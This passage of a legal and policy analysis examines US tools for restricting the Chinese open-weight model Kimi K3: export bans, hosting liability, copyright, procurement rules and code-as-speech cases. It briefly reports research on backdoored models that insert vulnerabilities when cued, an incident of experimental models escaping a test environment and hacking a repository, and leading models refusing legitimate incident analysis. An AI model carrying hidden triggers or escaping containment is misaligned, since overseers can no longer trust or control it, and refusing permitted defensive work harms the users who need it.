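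The ban on new agreements would work well against K3, because Moonshot's licence requires large hosts to sign an agreement before they sell access to the model. If Commerce forbade Moonshot to sign new agreements with Americans, large American hosts without one could not get permission. The same order would have little effect on models under the MIT licence, such as DeepSeek's R1, because that licence lets anyone use, change and sell the work.

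Commerce could also copy the Kaspersky decision's ban on resale and integration. That decision covered software that Kaspersky had developed "in whole or in part", and similar wording would cover a compressed K3, a fine-tune and probably a merge. The wording would be much harder to apply to a model that an American company had trained only on K3's outputs. Commerce attached a list of products to the Kaspersky decision, but it could not list derivatives that businesses have renamed and never announced.

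### The TikTok statute

The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which President Biden signed in April 2024, made it illegal for app stores and hosting companies to distribute, maintain or update TikTok for users in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it by 19 January 2025. Users faced no penalty, but a company that broke the law could owe up to $5,000 for every American who got access to the app as a result. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum penalty was around $850 billion.

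The Supreme Court upheld the Act two days before the deadline. TikTok went offline for less than a day and returned after President-elect Trump promised not to enforce the ban immediately. The companies that hosted its service relied on that promise, but Apple and Google kept the app out of their stores until mid-February, when the Justice Department gave them written assurances. With fines that large, some companies will obey a law even when the President says he is not enforcing it.

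The Act does not cover K3's weights. Apart from TikTok and ByteDance's other apps, it applies only to services with more than a million monthly users, where users have accounts and share content with each other, and a weight file has no accounts. Congress would have to pass a new statute to cover the weights. Unlike part 791, that statute would not need a foreign interest in property, and IEEPA's exemption for informational materials would not apply to it. It would still have to satisfy the First Amendment.

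### A version for model repositories and cloud services

A statute on this pattern could require Hugging Face to delete Moonshot's page and other users' mirrors, or to block American visitors. It could also bar companies from running K3 for customers, and bar marketplaces such as OpenRouter from sending K3 requests to those companies. All of these companies know, or can easily find out, that they are offering K3.

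The TikTok Act defines hosting to include cloud services and virtual servers, so a law that copied the definition would make companies that rent out machines, such as Hyperstack, responsible for whatever their customers load onto them. These companies could find out what customers were running only by inspecting their files, and many customers rent private machines to avoid such inspection. Congress could limit liability to hosts that know what a customer is running, but a customer who renamed the files would then face little risk of detection.

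Repositories would have a similar problem with altered copies. Hugging Face could automatically block exact duplicates of Moonshot's 96 weight files, but not compressed versions. To catch those, it would need to compare each new upload with K3's structure and weights, or rely on uploaders' descriptions of their models, which anyone trying to get around the ban would falsify.

The fine would also need rethinking. At $5,000 per user, a repository could owe $100 million for 20,000 downloads, whether people used the model to run power stations or to write homework. A large platform would probably respond by removing any model that might be Chinese or derived from a Chinese model, including some that the law allowed.

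### Making hosts liable

In 2025, the White House considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach. Axios attributed these terms to a source close to the administration. In the same period, officials dropped draft Commerce Department rules that would have used the department's supply-chain powers against Chinese open-weight models.

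Sharma wrote in September 2026 that the administration was reportedly considering such an order again. The White House has not issued one or published a draft.

By November, officials were discussing a milder plan to make companies that use Chinese models say so on their websites, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story. Three people told Reuters that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed the plan, partly as a way to discourage use of the models without angering industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the plan had much support or would become a formal rule.

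The reported terms of the liability order leave most of a host's legal questions unanswered, including whether "hosting" covers storage, what counts as a breach, and who could claim compensation. One possible legal basis is Part 791, under which Commerce could ban the hosting of Chinese models as a class and then permit it for companies that accepted certain conditions. But fines under IEEPA go to the government, and a President cannot simply give customers a new right to sue, so Commerce would have to require hosts to promise compensation in their contracts.

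A company that only stores files would also have a defence against many private lawsuits, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from liability for material others post. Section 230 may not protect a company that runs K3, because the model's answers come from the company's own machines.

The guarantee is the harder condition to meet. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe code normally but insert vulnerabilities when a particular cue appeared in the prompt. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A host could test K3 for months without trying a cue that triggers such behaviour. Cloud companies currently promise very little. Just Security reports that Microsoft, the only major provider to say publicly that it had tested a Chinese model, now describes models it does not sell directly as not "evaluated by Microsoft"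 and leaves the assessment to customers.

If hosts took the order literally, the most careful ones would stop hosting, leaving the business to companies with few assets to lose. A customer harmed by a breach might then win a lawsuit against a firm that could not pay. A narrower duty would make more sense. The government could require hosts to run specified tests, fix the faults they found and carry insurance, and make them liable if they didn't.

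The table compares the three designs. The first column assumes that Commerce copies the Kaspersky decision closely and again leaves existing users alone.

| Party | Kaspersky-style ban | TikTok-style statute for models | Liability order, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | No new agreements with Americans | Loses its American hosts | No direct duty |
| US company that stores the files | Covered only if Commerce adds free hosting to the ban | Must remove them or risk fines per user | Unclear |
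| US company that runs K3 for customers | No new licence and no resale | Must stop or risk fines per user | May continue if it gives the guarantee and accepts liability |
| US business that builds on K3 | May use its copy but not sell products containing it | May use its copy but could lose its host | No direct duty, but probably higher prices |
| Private person with a copy | May keep and run it | May keep and run it | May keep and run it |

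### Objections and replies

American companies often choose Chinese models because they can run them on their own machines. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The company tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. It then ran Zhipu's GLM 5.2 on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Uren recounts this in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) and concludes that an outright ban would not make sense. Commerce could answer this objection by permitting defensive security work, but it would have to do so in advance, because a company under attack cannot wait for a licence.

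A ban on American hosts could also make data less secure. Airbnb told Reuters that it runs the few Chinese models it uses only through approved US providers, which keep its data separate. If those providers had to stop hosting Chinese models, some businesses would switch to American models, but others might send their customers' data to a host in Singapore or to Moonshot itself. Just Security's version of the ban would also stop American firms from sending requests to services in China, but not necessarily from using K3 through a service in a third country. To prevent that, Commerce would have to cover those services too.

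The Atlantic Council commentary asks how a ban would treat an American company that runs a Chinese model on local servers, a version that an American start-up has improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. As written, Part 791 is broad enough to cover all three. Treating them alike is harder to justify, because the start-up may have removed the fault that worried the government, and the local servers may not be connected to the internet.

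Some supporters of restrictions share part of this concern. In the Just Security article on testing, a former State Department official warns that a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies. The official recommends regular government testing, at an estimated $60 million a year, followed by standards and then restrictions. *Regulate, Don't Ban*, the opposing article in Just Security, proposes requiring both American and Chinese models to pass safety tests before entering the market. Hosts could follow either system by offering only models that had passed, but neither system would do much about a failed model that people had already downloaded.

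### Takedown notices and the LLaMA leak

Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a copyright owner can get files removed from a website by sending the host a notice. A host that removes the material promptly keeps its protection from damages, so most hosts take the file down without first deciding whether the claim is valid. If the uploader objects, the host can restore the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues.

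In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models only to approved researchers, but about a week after the announcement somebody posted them as a torrent, which lets people who download a file share pieces of it with each other. Meta sent takedown notices to sites that carried copies or links, and GitHub removed one project that contained only a script for fetching the weights. The torrent kept circulating, and converted copies remained easy to find for months. That July Meta offered the next version, Llama 2, for general download under a licence that set rules for all users and required very large companies to get separate permission.

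The notices made LLaMA slightly harder to get but did not test whether Meta owned a copyright in the weights, which is doubtful. American copyright protects human creativity, and the Supreme Court held in 1991 that hard work alone does not earn protection for a list of facts, in that case a telephone directory. A developer chooses the training data and the architecture, but an algorithm calculates the weights. The best argument for protection is that copyright covers the machine-readable form of a program, which, like weights, is generated by a computer and unreadable to people. But that form is a translation of code that a programmer wrote, and K3's weights have no human-written original. American courts do not seem to have settled the question.

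The US government could not use takedown notices against K3 even if copyright protects the weights. Only the copyright owner or its agent can send one, and Moonshot has given everyone permission to copy the files. Anthropic could not send one merely because Moonshot had trained K3 on Fable's answers. Copyright probably does not protect those answers, since no human wrote them, and K3's files do not contain Fable's weights. Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers to build competing models from its outputs, but those terms do not bind non-customers who download K3.

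*Regulate, Don't Ban* also suggests taking intellectual-property complaints to the International Trade Commission, which can bar infringing imports from the American market. But in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* that the commission's power over imported "articles" covers only physical goods, not digital files sent electronically. Under that ruling, the commission could block weights imported on disks but not weights downloaded from abroad.

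### Moonshot's licence

Moonshot could use private law against American hosts. If copyright protects the weights, a large host that sells K3 without a separate agreement is infringing, and Moonshot could send notices, ask for an injunction and claim damages. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an appeals court accepted that the owner of freely available software can enforce licence conditions through copyright.

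If copyright does not protect the weights, Moonshot's licence is at most a contract. Moonshot would have to show that the host had agreed to it, which is difficult if the host got the files from a third party's mirror and never accepted any terms. Large cloud companies would probably negotiate anyway, since they would rather pay a fee than become the test case, and they may want technical help with the next model. Just Security notes that customers might never see the terms these companies agree to.

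Doubts about whether copyright protects weights also matter to the government. A ban on new agreements with Moonshot keeps large hosts from offering K3 only if they legally need an agreement. If a court ruled that copyright doesn't protect weights, a host with an unlicensed copy could carry on without Moonshot's permission, and Commerce would have to ban hosting K3 directly.

### How far removal would cut access

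Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* describes a ban as nearly impossible to enforce once the weights are available for download. That is true of possession, but use would be easier to restrict. K3 needs at least eight very expensive processors, so most Americans who use it presumably do so through a company that runs it for them. If the law stopped all American companies from offering this service and also covered foreign services, American commercial use would probably fall by well over half. This is a guess, since nobody publishes a full count of K3's users. But large businesses have lawyers and auditors, and would be unlikely to risk a fine to save money on a model.

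Removing the files from Hugging Face would have a much smaller effect on a determined engineer. Alibaba runs a similar Chinese platform, ModelScope, where Moonshot has posted earlier models, and an American law could not make it delete anything. People who already have K3 could also share it directly. The full K3 is about seven times the size of the LLaMA torrent, which was about 219 gigabytes, but the compressed version, at 330 gigabytes, is only about 1.5 times the size. Someone with a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second would need about a week to send one full copy, or a day and a half for the compressed one. If a few dozen people shared pieces, someone with a fast connection could download the full model within a day.

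A torrent uploaded by a stranger might contain altered weights or malicious code, and after removal a user could no longer check the files against an official page on a familiar American site. Moonshot could solve most of this problem by publishing digital fingerprints of the original files on its own website, but these could not verify compressed versions. Removal would therefore discourage careful businesses more than hobbyists or criminals.

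## Government purchasing rules

A purchasing rule avoids many of the legal problems with a ban on Kimi K3 because the government decides only what it will pay for. It does not have to show that Moonshot keeps an interest in a downloaded file, as the Commerce Department would under its rules on foreign technology. The government also does not need IEEPA to turn down a product, so that law's exemption for informational materials is not an obstacle. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), the Supreme Court held that the government can choose its suppliers and set its terms much as a private business can.

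Companies that Congress has excluded by name have mostly lost in court. In 2017 Congress barred federal agencies from using Kaspersky's software, and the company argued that this was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without a trial. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2018, finding that Congress was protecting federal computers rather than punishing Kaspersky. Huawei lost a similar case in Texas in 2020. But officials may not use contracts to punish a supplier for its speech.

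### How a purchasing rule restricts use

The government can restrict a product through a contract clause that forbids a supplier to deliver it, to use it while doing the work, or to use it at all. The supplier usually certifies that it complies before it gets the contract. A "flow-down" provision requires the supplier to put the same clause in its subcontracts, so the restriction can bind a small software firm that has never dealt with a federal agency.

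Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $29,000 per claim at the 2025 rate. Suppose a company falsely certifies that its software contains no Chinese model, then bills the Pentagon a total of $2 million in 12 monthly invoices. If a court treated the whole price as the loss, the company would owe $6 million, plus about $170,000 to $340,000 in penalties. The company would argue that the software worked and that the government's actual loss was much smaller.

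"Knowingly" covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, but not an honest mistake. A contractor might therefore be liable if it signed without asking its supplier, but probably not if it asked and the supplier lied convincingly. The false statement must also be important enough to affect the government's decision to pay. Private whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and usually keep 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered, which gives an engineer who knows what is inside a product a good reason to report a false statement about it.

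### Huawei, ZTE and section 889

Section 889 of the 2019 defence act shows how far such a clause can extend. It covers equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies that make radios and cameras. The first part, in force since August 2019, stops agencies from buying products or services that use this equipment as a substantial or essential component. The second part, in force since August 2020, stops agencies from contracting with a company that uses such equipment, even if the use has nothing to do with the government's work, so a caterer with a Huawei router in its office could lose a military catering contract.

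The restriction on what contractors supply also applies to subcontractors, but the restriction on a contractor's own use does not. Before certifying, a company must make a "reasonable inquiry" into the information it already has, but it doesn't need to commission an audit. This standard works acceptably for routers, which have the maker's name on the case, but it would be much weaker for a model that somebody had renamed.

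Congress paid for the removal of equipment from American telephone networks through a separate programme rather than through Section 889. It set up the programme in 2020, mainly for small and rural carriers, and initially gave it $1.9 billion. Carriers asked for about $5.6 billion, and the Federal Communications Commission accepted roughly $4.98 billion of their costs. Congress covered the remaining $3.08 billion only in December 2024. The House Homeland Security Committee cites this "rip and replace" programme, which it puts at $5 billion, as a warning about Chinese AI.

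### DeepSeek in Pentagon systems

The main federal restriction on Chinese models is section 1532 of the 2026 defence act, which President Trump signed in December 2025. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* reproduces the text. The section gave the Defense Secretary 30 days to remove "covered artificial intelligence" from the department's systems and devices. The term covers anything developed by DeepSeek, by its parent High Flyer, or by companies that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds a stake of at least 20 per cent.

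Contractors may not use these models "with respect to the performance of a contract" with the department. This is narrower than the second part of section 889. For example, a shipbuilder can still use DeepSeek to sort job applications for its commercial yard. The Secretary can waive the ban case by case for research, testing, counterterrorism and similar military operations, or mission-critical functions, but must take steps to reduce the risk.

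For other Chinese developers, the Secretary only has to "consider" issuing guidance that excludes models that pose a security risk. Section 1532 does not already bar AI systems from China generally, although the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes it as if it did. Moonshot is based in China, so it meets the definition of a company that such guidance could cover. Until the Secretary issues guidance, section 1532 does not stop a Pentagon contractor from using K3.

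The word "developed" also leaves it unclear whether the section covers models that other companies have built from DeepSeek's. In 2025 the American company Perplexity took DeepSeek's R1, trained it further to remove Chinese censorship, and released the result as R1 1776. Perplexity would say that it developed the new model, but the Pentagon could answer that DeepSeek had developed nearly all of it.

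Other provisions of the act affect AI contractors wherever their models come from. Section 1513 requires physical and cybersecurity standards for the AI that the department adopts, and Lawfare notes that these standards will become requirements in the relevant contracts.

Several agencies and states acted before Congress did. The Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek in January 2025, and the Commerce Department barred it from government devices that March. Texas, New York and Virginia banned the DeepSeek app from state devices within about two weeks of each other. These states worried mainly that the app sends users' data to China. If a state office used DeepSeek's weights through an American cloud company, that would raise a different problem, which an app ban might not cover. In October 2026, Beijing protested against a federal order on government use of Chinese AI. The order evidently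 did not satisfy Congress, since House committees were still asking for a federal ban a month later.

### What Congress is considering

Section 1651 of the Senate's 2027 defence bill would add ten developers to the ban, including Zhipu, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, ByteDance and K3's developer, Moonshot. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) contains the version that the Armed Services Committee reported on 15 June, six weeks before Moonshot released K3's weights. The drafting looks hurried because one entry reads "the Chinese company Mistral-rival Minimax", apparently a phrase from a news article.

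The bill would also require the Secretary to issue the guidance that current law only directs him to consider, and contractors would have 90 days to comply. That period would not apply to the ban on the ten named developers. The existing ban took effect 30 days after the 2026 act was enacted, and section 1651 adds names to it without setting a new deadline. Read literally, the bill would give contractors no time after it became law to stop using K3 or Alibaba's Qwen on Pentagon work.

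The China FIREWALL Act, H.R. 10670, would apply to the whole federal government. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced it on 1 October 2026. According to Zhou, agencies would have to remove models made by "foreign entities of concern" and could not buy software that relies on them. The White House budget office would have 60 days to write the rules, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. The Star's *China-tied AI tools like DeepSeek face US federal ban over ‘threat’* (2025) describes an earlier proposal, the No Adversarial AI Act of June 2025, which would have had the government publish a list of barred models and update it every 180 days. Such a list would quickly go out of date, since people posted altered versions of K3 within days of its release.

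Neither bill appears close to passing. Senate Democrats blocked the defence bill in mid-July over the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. House Republicans planned to attach a disputed voting law to it, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026). Section 1651 was still a proposal in mid-October, and the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists no compromise text. Congress often finishes the annual defence bill in December, but any bill it has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses when the new Congress begins.

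### The definition of a derivative model

Section 1651 would also bar derivative models, which it defines as models whose weights, parameters or "training outputs" are "derived in whole or in material part" from another model. Its examples include fine-tuning, quantization (compressing a model by storing its weights less precisely), distillation and merging.

This solves some of the problems that compression and renaming cause for other legal tools. The 330-gigabyte version of K3 is plainly a derivative, whatever its digital fingerprint. So is K3 with a small set of added weights, because it still contains the original weights. Renaming the model does not change the legal result, although it makes the model harder to find.

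The definition is harder to apply to distillation. Suppose an American laboratory trains a model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens, and K3 generated 150 billion of them, mostly worked solutions to mathematics problems. That is 1 per cent of the training data, which hardly seems material, but those solutions might account for much of the model's skill at mathematics. The bill does not specify whether to measure data, computing or results. Developers also often train on text that other models have written, and a laboratory may not know how much of the text it collected from the web came from K3.

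Section 1650 of the same bill would require AI vendors to identify propaganda from foreign adversaries when it appears among a model's sources, but it expressly does not prohibit training on material of any origin. A vendor could therefore train on Chinese state newspapers without breaching section 1650, but training heavily on K3's summaries of the same articles could make its model a forbidden derivative under section 1651.

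The bill also treats an American company that produces or provides a derivative of a Chinese model as a "covered artificial intelligence company". The Secretary could then issue guidance against the company's other models, including those not derived from Chinese models, if he decided that they posed a security risk. Nvidia has published reasoning models based on Qwen, so it would meet the definition. The Pentagon is unlikely to exclude Nvidia, but the wording would allow the Secretary to try. A better draft would restrict only the derivative.

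### A test case: Cursor's Composer 2

Anysphere built Composer 2 on a Moonshot base and presented the model as its own. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the model's origin became public only after an independent developer identified the base. An Anysphere employee then said that the base accounted for about a quarter of the computing that went into the finished model. Even so, it would be hard to argue that the starting weights were immaterial to the result.

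Whether a contractor may use Composer 2 to write maintenance software for the Navy depends on which rule applies and where the contractor uses the tool.

| Rule | An agency buys Cursor with Composer 2 | A contractor uses it on Pentagon work | A contractor uses it only for other customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1532, in force | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Section 1651, if enacted | Barred at the Pentagon | Barred | Allowed |
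| H.R. 10670, if enacted | Barred at every agency | Probably allowed, if the finished software runs without the model | Allowed |
| A rule modelled on the second part of section 889 | Barred | Barred | Barred |

A rule modelled on section 889 would have by far the largest effect on the commercial market, because large cloud companies sell to federal agencies as well as to private customers. Under section 1651, such a company could still run K3 for a bank as long as it did not use the model in its Pentagon work. Under a rule like section 889, the government would refuse to deal with anyone who used K3, so the company would have to give up either K3 or its federal contracts. Most large companies would quickly give up K3. Moonshot would then lose hosting partners even though no official had banned it from the American market. The rule would not affect a private person who had a copy of the model,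 unless that person wanted a government contract.

The Navy's contracting officer might not learn about the Moonshot base model, because the officer would see an American supplier and an American product name. Payment records might not reveal it either. Airbnb and DoorDash, which also use Chinese models, told the House committees that they had no commercial agreements with Chinese developers and had not paid them.

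Section 1652 of the Senate bill would require contractors to supply an "artificial intelligence functional bill of materials" before the Pentagon awarded, renewed or extended a contract. This document would list each model's name, version, supplier, licence, origin and lineage. Contractors would also have to describe the training data and be able to deliver an updated list within 48 hours of a request. An honest list from Anysphere would show the officer Moonshot's name, but if the list was false, the officer could act on the false statement only after somebody discovered it.

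Even an honest contractor may struggle to complete the list. DoorDash told the committees that it had authorised and deployed 25 Chinese model families, but it counted only those on which it had spent $5,000 or more to run. Its count therefore left out smaller uses, which might still matter under a strict clause.

### Tracing a model's origin

Investigators can often identify a model's ancestor if they have both sets of weights. Training starts from random numbers, so separately trained models have unrelated weights, while a fine-tuned model keeps much of its parent's pattern. In 2025 Sally Zhu and colleagues at Stanford used this to build a statistical test of whether two models had independent origins. They ran it on all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. The test still worked after substantial further training.

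A contracting officer who buys a hosted service can usually see only the model's answers. Ivica Nikolic, Teodora Baluta and Prateek Saxena studied that harder case in the same year by comparing the outputs of more than 600 models. Their method found 80 to 90 per cent of the derived models, and 90 to 95 per cent of the models it flagged were derivatives. That is accurate enough to decide which suppliers to question, but not to accuse one of fraud. The largest models in their tests had about 4 billion weights, compared with K3's 2.8 trillion. A supplier that expected a test could also try to disguise its model.

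Experts can also disagree about what a match means. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in a Huawei model and those in one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and concluded that Huawei had copied Qwen. Huawei denied it, and other engineers questioned whether the measure could distinguish copying from similar design. If a federal agency cancelled a contract on this kind of evidence, the contractor would probably sue.

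Distillation is the most difficult case. The new model has its own weights, so comparing them with K3's would reveal little, and similar answers may only mean that both developers used similar data. Section 1651 would therefore make contractors responsible for distillation that neither they nor the government can reliably detect. The officer would have to depend on training records and whistleblowers.

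### The House committees' report

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China spent seven months examining American companies' use of Chinese models and published their report, "Beijing's AI Playbook", on 20 November 2026. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) says the committees also asked whether American businesses had to choose between expensive closed models and cheap Chinese ones.

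The report's best evidence comes from the committees' study of Anysphere, DoorDash and Airbnb. Airbnb uses customised Qwen models. Bot Mutiny reports that an assistant built on them handles about 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day, and that another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. The committees called the three cases illustrative and, in the parts of the report that Bot Mutiny reviewed, did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

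The committees' broader figures are less informative about American use. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads from the leading repository over the previous year, but people worldwide download from it, and automated systems often fetch the same files repeatedly. One downloaded copy can also serve millions of customers. A ranking the committees consulted better explains the demand for Chinese models, because the highest-ranked American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

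The chairmen fear a repeat of the Huawei case. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, summarises their argument that removing Chinese models once they are established would take years and cost taxpayers billions. The comparison is only partly convincing, because replacing a model, unlike replacing a radio, requires no work on towers. DoorDash said that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. The committees argue more convincingly that derivatives of these models are harder to find than radios. If a government cannot find them, it will struggle to estimate the cost of removing them.

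The report makes 12 recommendations. The committees want Congress to bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow waivers, and the government to develop a standard for recording where models come from. They also want an American open-weight programme and systematic testing of Chinese models. The open-weight programme might change businesses' choice of models more than the ban would, since most businesses don't sell to the government and choose Chinese models for their low price and quality.

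The committees would also keep Chinese models out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Purchasing rules are not enough for this, because a private electricity company may have no federal contract. Congress or a regulator would have to impose the restriction directly. A purchasing rule also would not have stopped the attacker who, according to public reports cited by the committees, used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model to breach South Korean banks in autumn 2026.

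### The designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon can also exclude a supplier that Congress has not named, as it did in 2026 with the American developer Anthropic. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also announced that no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. This ban was even broader than section 889, and Anthropic argued that the law allowed him to restrict only the use of Claude on Pentagon contracts.

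The Pentagon had based the designation on two statutes, and the courts ruled differently on each. In August a federal court in California found that the designation under one statute was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

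The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This reasoning would support excluding almost any developer that runs or updates a model for the military, including one that merely disagrees with the Pentagon about how the model should be used. The reasoning applies rather poorly to K3, because Moonshot would have no control over a copy on a Pentagon server.

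## When US courts treat computer code as protected speech

The First Amendment, which bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech, could limit several of the tools described so far. No appeals court has decided whether model weights are speech, so lawyers argue from cases about computer code: encryption programs, a program that unlocks DVDs, and files for printing guns.

In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, the most recent appeals ruling on the subject, Judge Krause (2026) distinguished between coverage, which is whether the First Amendment applies to a piece of code at all, and protection, which is whether it stops the government from restricting that code. Courts have often agreed with programmers that the First Amendment covers their code but still ruled against them.

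The answers also vary by region because each federal appeals court, or circuit, binds only the trial courts in its own group of states, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether code is speech.

### Source code and object code

Programmers write source code in a language such as C or Python, which other programmers can read. Before a computer can run it, a program called a compiler must translate it into object code, a long series of ones and zeros that hardly anyone can read.

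Harold Abelson, a computer scientist at MIT, once explained to a court how source code can express an idea. He used an ancient method for finding square roots: guess the root, divide the number by the guess, average the result with the guess, and repeat until the answer is accurate enough. For the number 2, a first guess of 1 leads to 1.5, then about 1.417, then about 1.414. The method takes only a few lines in the programming language Lisp, and a programmer can learn it by reading them. Almost nobody could learn it from the compiled version, which would calculate the same root.

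### Snuffle and the demand for a licence

Abelson was giving evidence for Daniel Bernstein. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Bernstein had noticed that the arms-export rules treated encryption programs as munitions but did not control one-way hash functions, which turn a message into a short string from which nobody can practically recover the message. He designed Snuffle, a method for turning a hash function into an encryption system, partly to show that this distinction was absurd. His source code filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until somebody added one.

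In June 1992 Daniel Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish Snuffle, his encryption program. Officials replied that Snuffle was a munition, and that he would need a licence to export his academic paper, his source code or a set of instructions he had written in English. He sued in February 1995. Four months later the department said that its rules did not restrict the paper after all.

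Judge Marilyn Hall Patel, in San Francisco, ruled for Bernstein three times. In April 1996 she held that source code is speech. That December she held that the State Department's licensing of encryption software was an unlawful prior restraint, a requirement to get permission before speaking. President Clinton had just moved encryption licensing to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein added Commerce to his lawsuit. In August 1997 Patel struck down Commerce's rules too, partly because they treated encryption differently from other software.

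The judge ordered the Commerce Department not to enforce the rules, then suspended most of that order while the government appealed, though Bernstein could still post Snuffle and its updates. Two weeks later the appeals court suspended that permission too, without giving a reason, according to the case archive of EFF, a digital-rights group that supported the lawsuit.

### What the 1999 panel held

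A Ninth Circuit panel ruled 2–1 for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The majority first had to decide whether he could challenge the whole licensing scheme without applying for a licence. A speaker may do so if the scheme is closely enough connected with expression and gives officials wide power to suppress speech they dislike.

The rules clearly gave officials that power, because Commerce could refuse any licence it thought inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. The connection with expression was harder to establish. Bernstein's witnesses had shown that cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations, to state a method exactly so colleagues can test it, and the government offered no evidence against this. It argued instead that it was regulating the software's function, not its expression. Judge Betty Fletcher answered that source code cannot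 control a computer until somebody compiles it. She added that speech does not lose its protection because it has some functionality, since computers would soon respond to spoken commands and the government could not require a licence to talk on that ground.

The judges then asked whether the scheme had enough safeguards. A licensing system for speech needs a short, fixed deadline and prompt court review, and sometimes the government must also bring the case itself. Commerce had 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline, and an applicant could not challenge a refusal in court. The panel concluded that the scheme was unconstitutional.

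The holding covered only encryption software in source-code form, as cryptographers use it, under a scheme that gave officials almost unlimited discretion. Fletcher expressly declined to hold that all software is expressive: "Much of it surely is not." The panel gave no opinion on object code, because Snuffle did not include any and neither side had offered evidence about how cryptographers might use it to express ideas. The judges also did not decide how strong a justification the government would need for a rule without these procedural faults.

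Even so, the ruling for Bernstein also invalidated the rules on object code. The government had asked the judges to leave those rules in place, but they refused because the regulations treated software as a single category, and separating source code from object code would have meant rewriting the text line by line. A regulation that treated the two separately might have survived in part.

Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics sometimes use source code to discuss ideas, but thought most people who obtain encryption code simply want to encrypt something. He considered the code a tool for building a machine, and thought exporting it was closer to conduct than to speech. Judge Myron Bright joined Fletcher but conceded that Nelson had a point about the code's function, and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

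### Why the opinion binds no court

The ruling changed nothing in practice. The injunction was still suspended, and the government announced that anyone posting encryption software online must still comply with the licensing rules, according to a notice archived by the Bureau of Industry and Security. On 30 September 1999, after the court's judges voted, Chief Judge Hug (1999) ordered a rehearing of *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion. A withdrawn opinion is not precedent, even within the Ninth Circuit, but judges may use its reasoning if they find it persuasive. Lawyers still cite the Bernstein opinion as a source of the idea that code is speech.

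In January 2000 the Commerce Department relaxed its rules for publicly available encryption source code, and the appeals court cancelled the rehearing and sent the case back to Patel. Bernstein renewed his challenge in 2002, arguing that the new rules were still too burdensome. At a hearing that October, Justice Department lawyer Anthony Coppolino said that the government did not want researchers at conferences to email it every time they changed an algorithm, and that commercial book publishers did not need licences.

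Patel relied on these assurances and ended the case in 2003 without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional. Accounts of the ruling differ. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* describes a summary judgment for the government on 8 July because Bernstein lacked standing to sue. Bernstein's site, cr.yp.to, describes a dismissal because the dispute was not ripe. The government had asked for either a dismissal or a summary judgment, which may explain the different labels. McCullagh (2003), reporting for CNET, dated the dismissal to 15 October, but July is more likely because 15 October was the day Bernstein issued his press release.

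Under both descriptions, the reason was that nobody was threatening to prosecute Bernstein. *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003) quotes the passage in which Judge Patel allowed him to return to court if he ever faced "a concrete threat of enforcement". He had won four rulings against the old regulations, but they left no binding precedent.

### *Junger v. Daley*

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. The government told him that he needed a licence to export the software but not his textbook. A trial judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that people overwhelmingly export encryption source code for its function.

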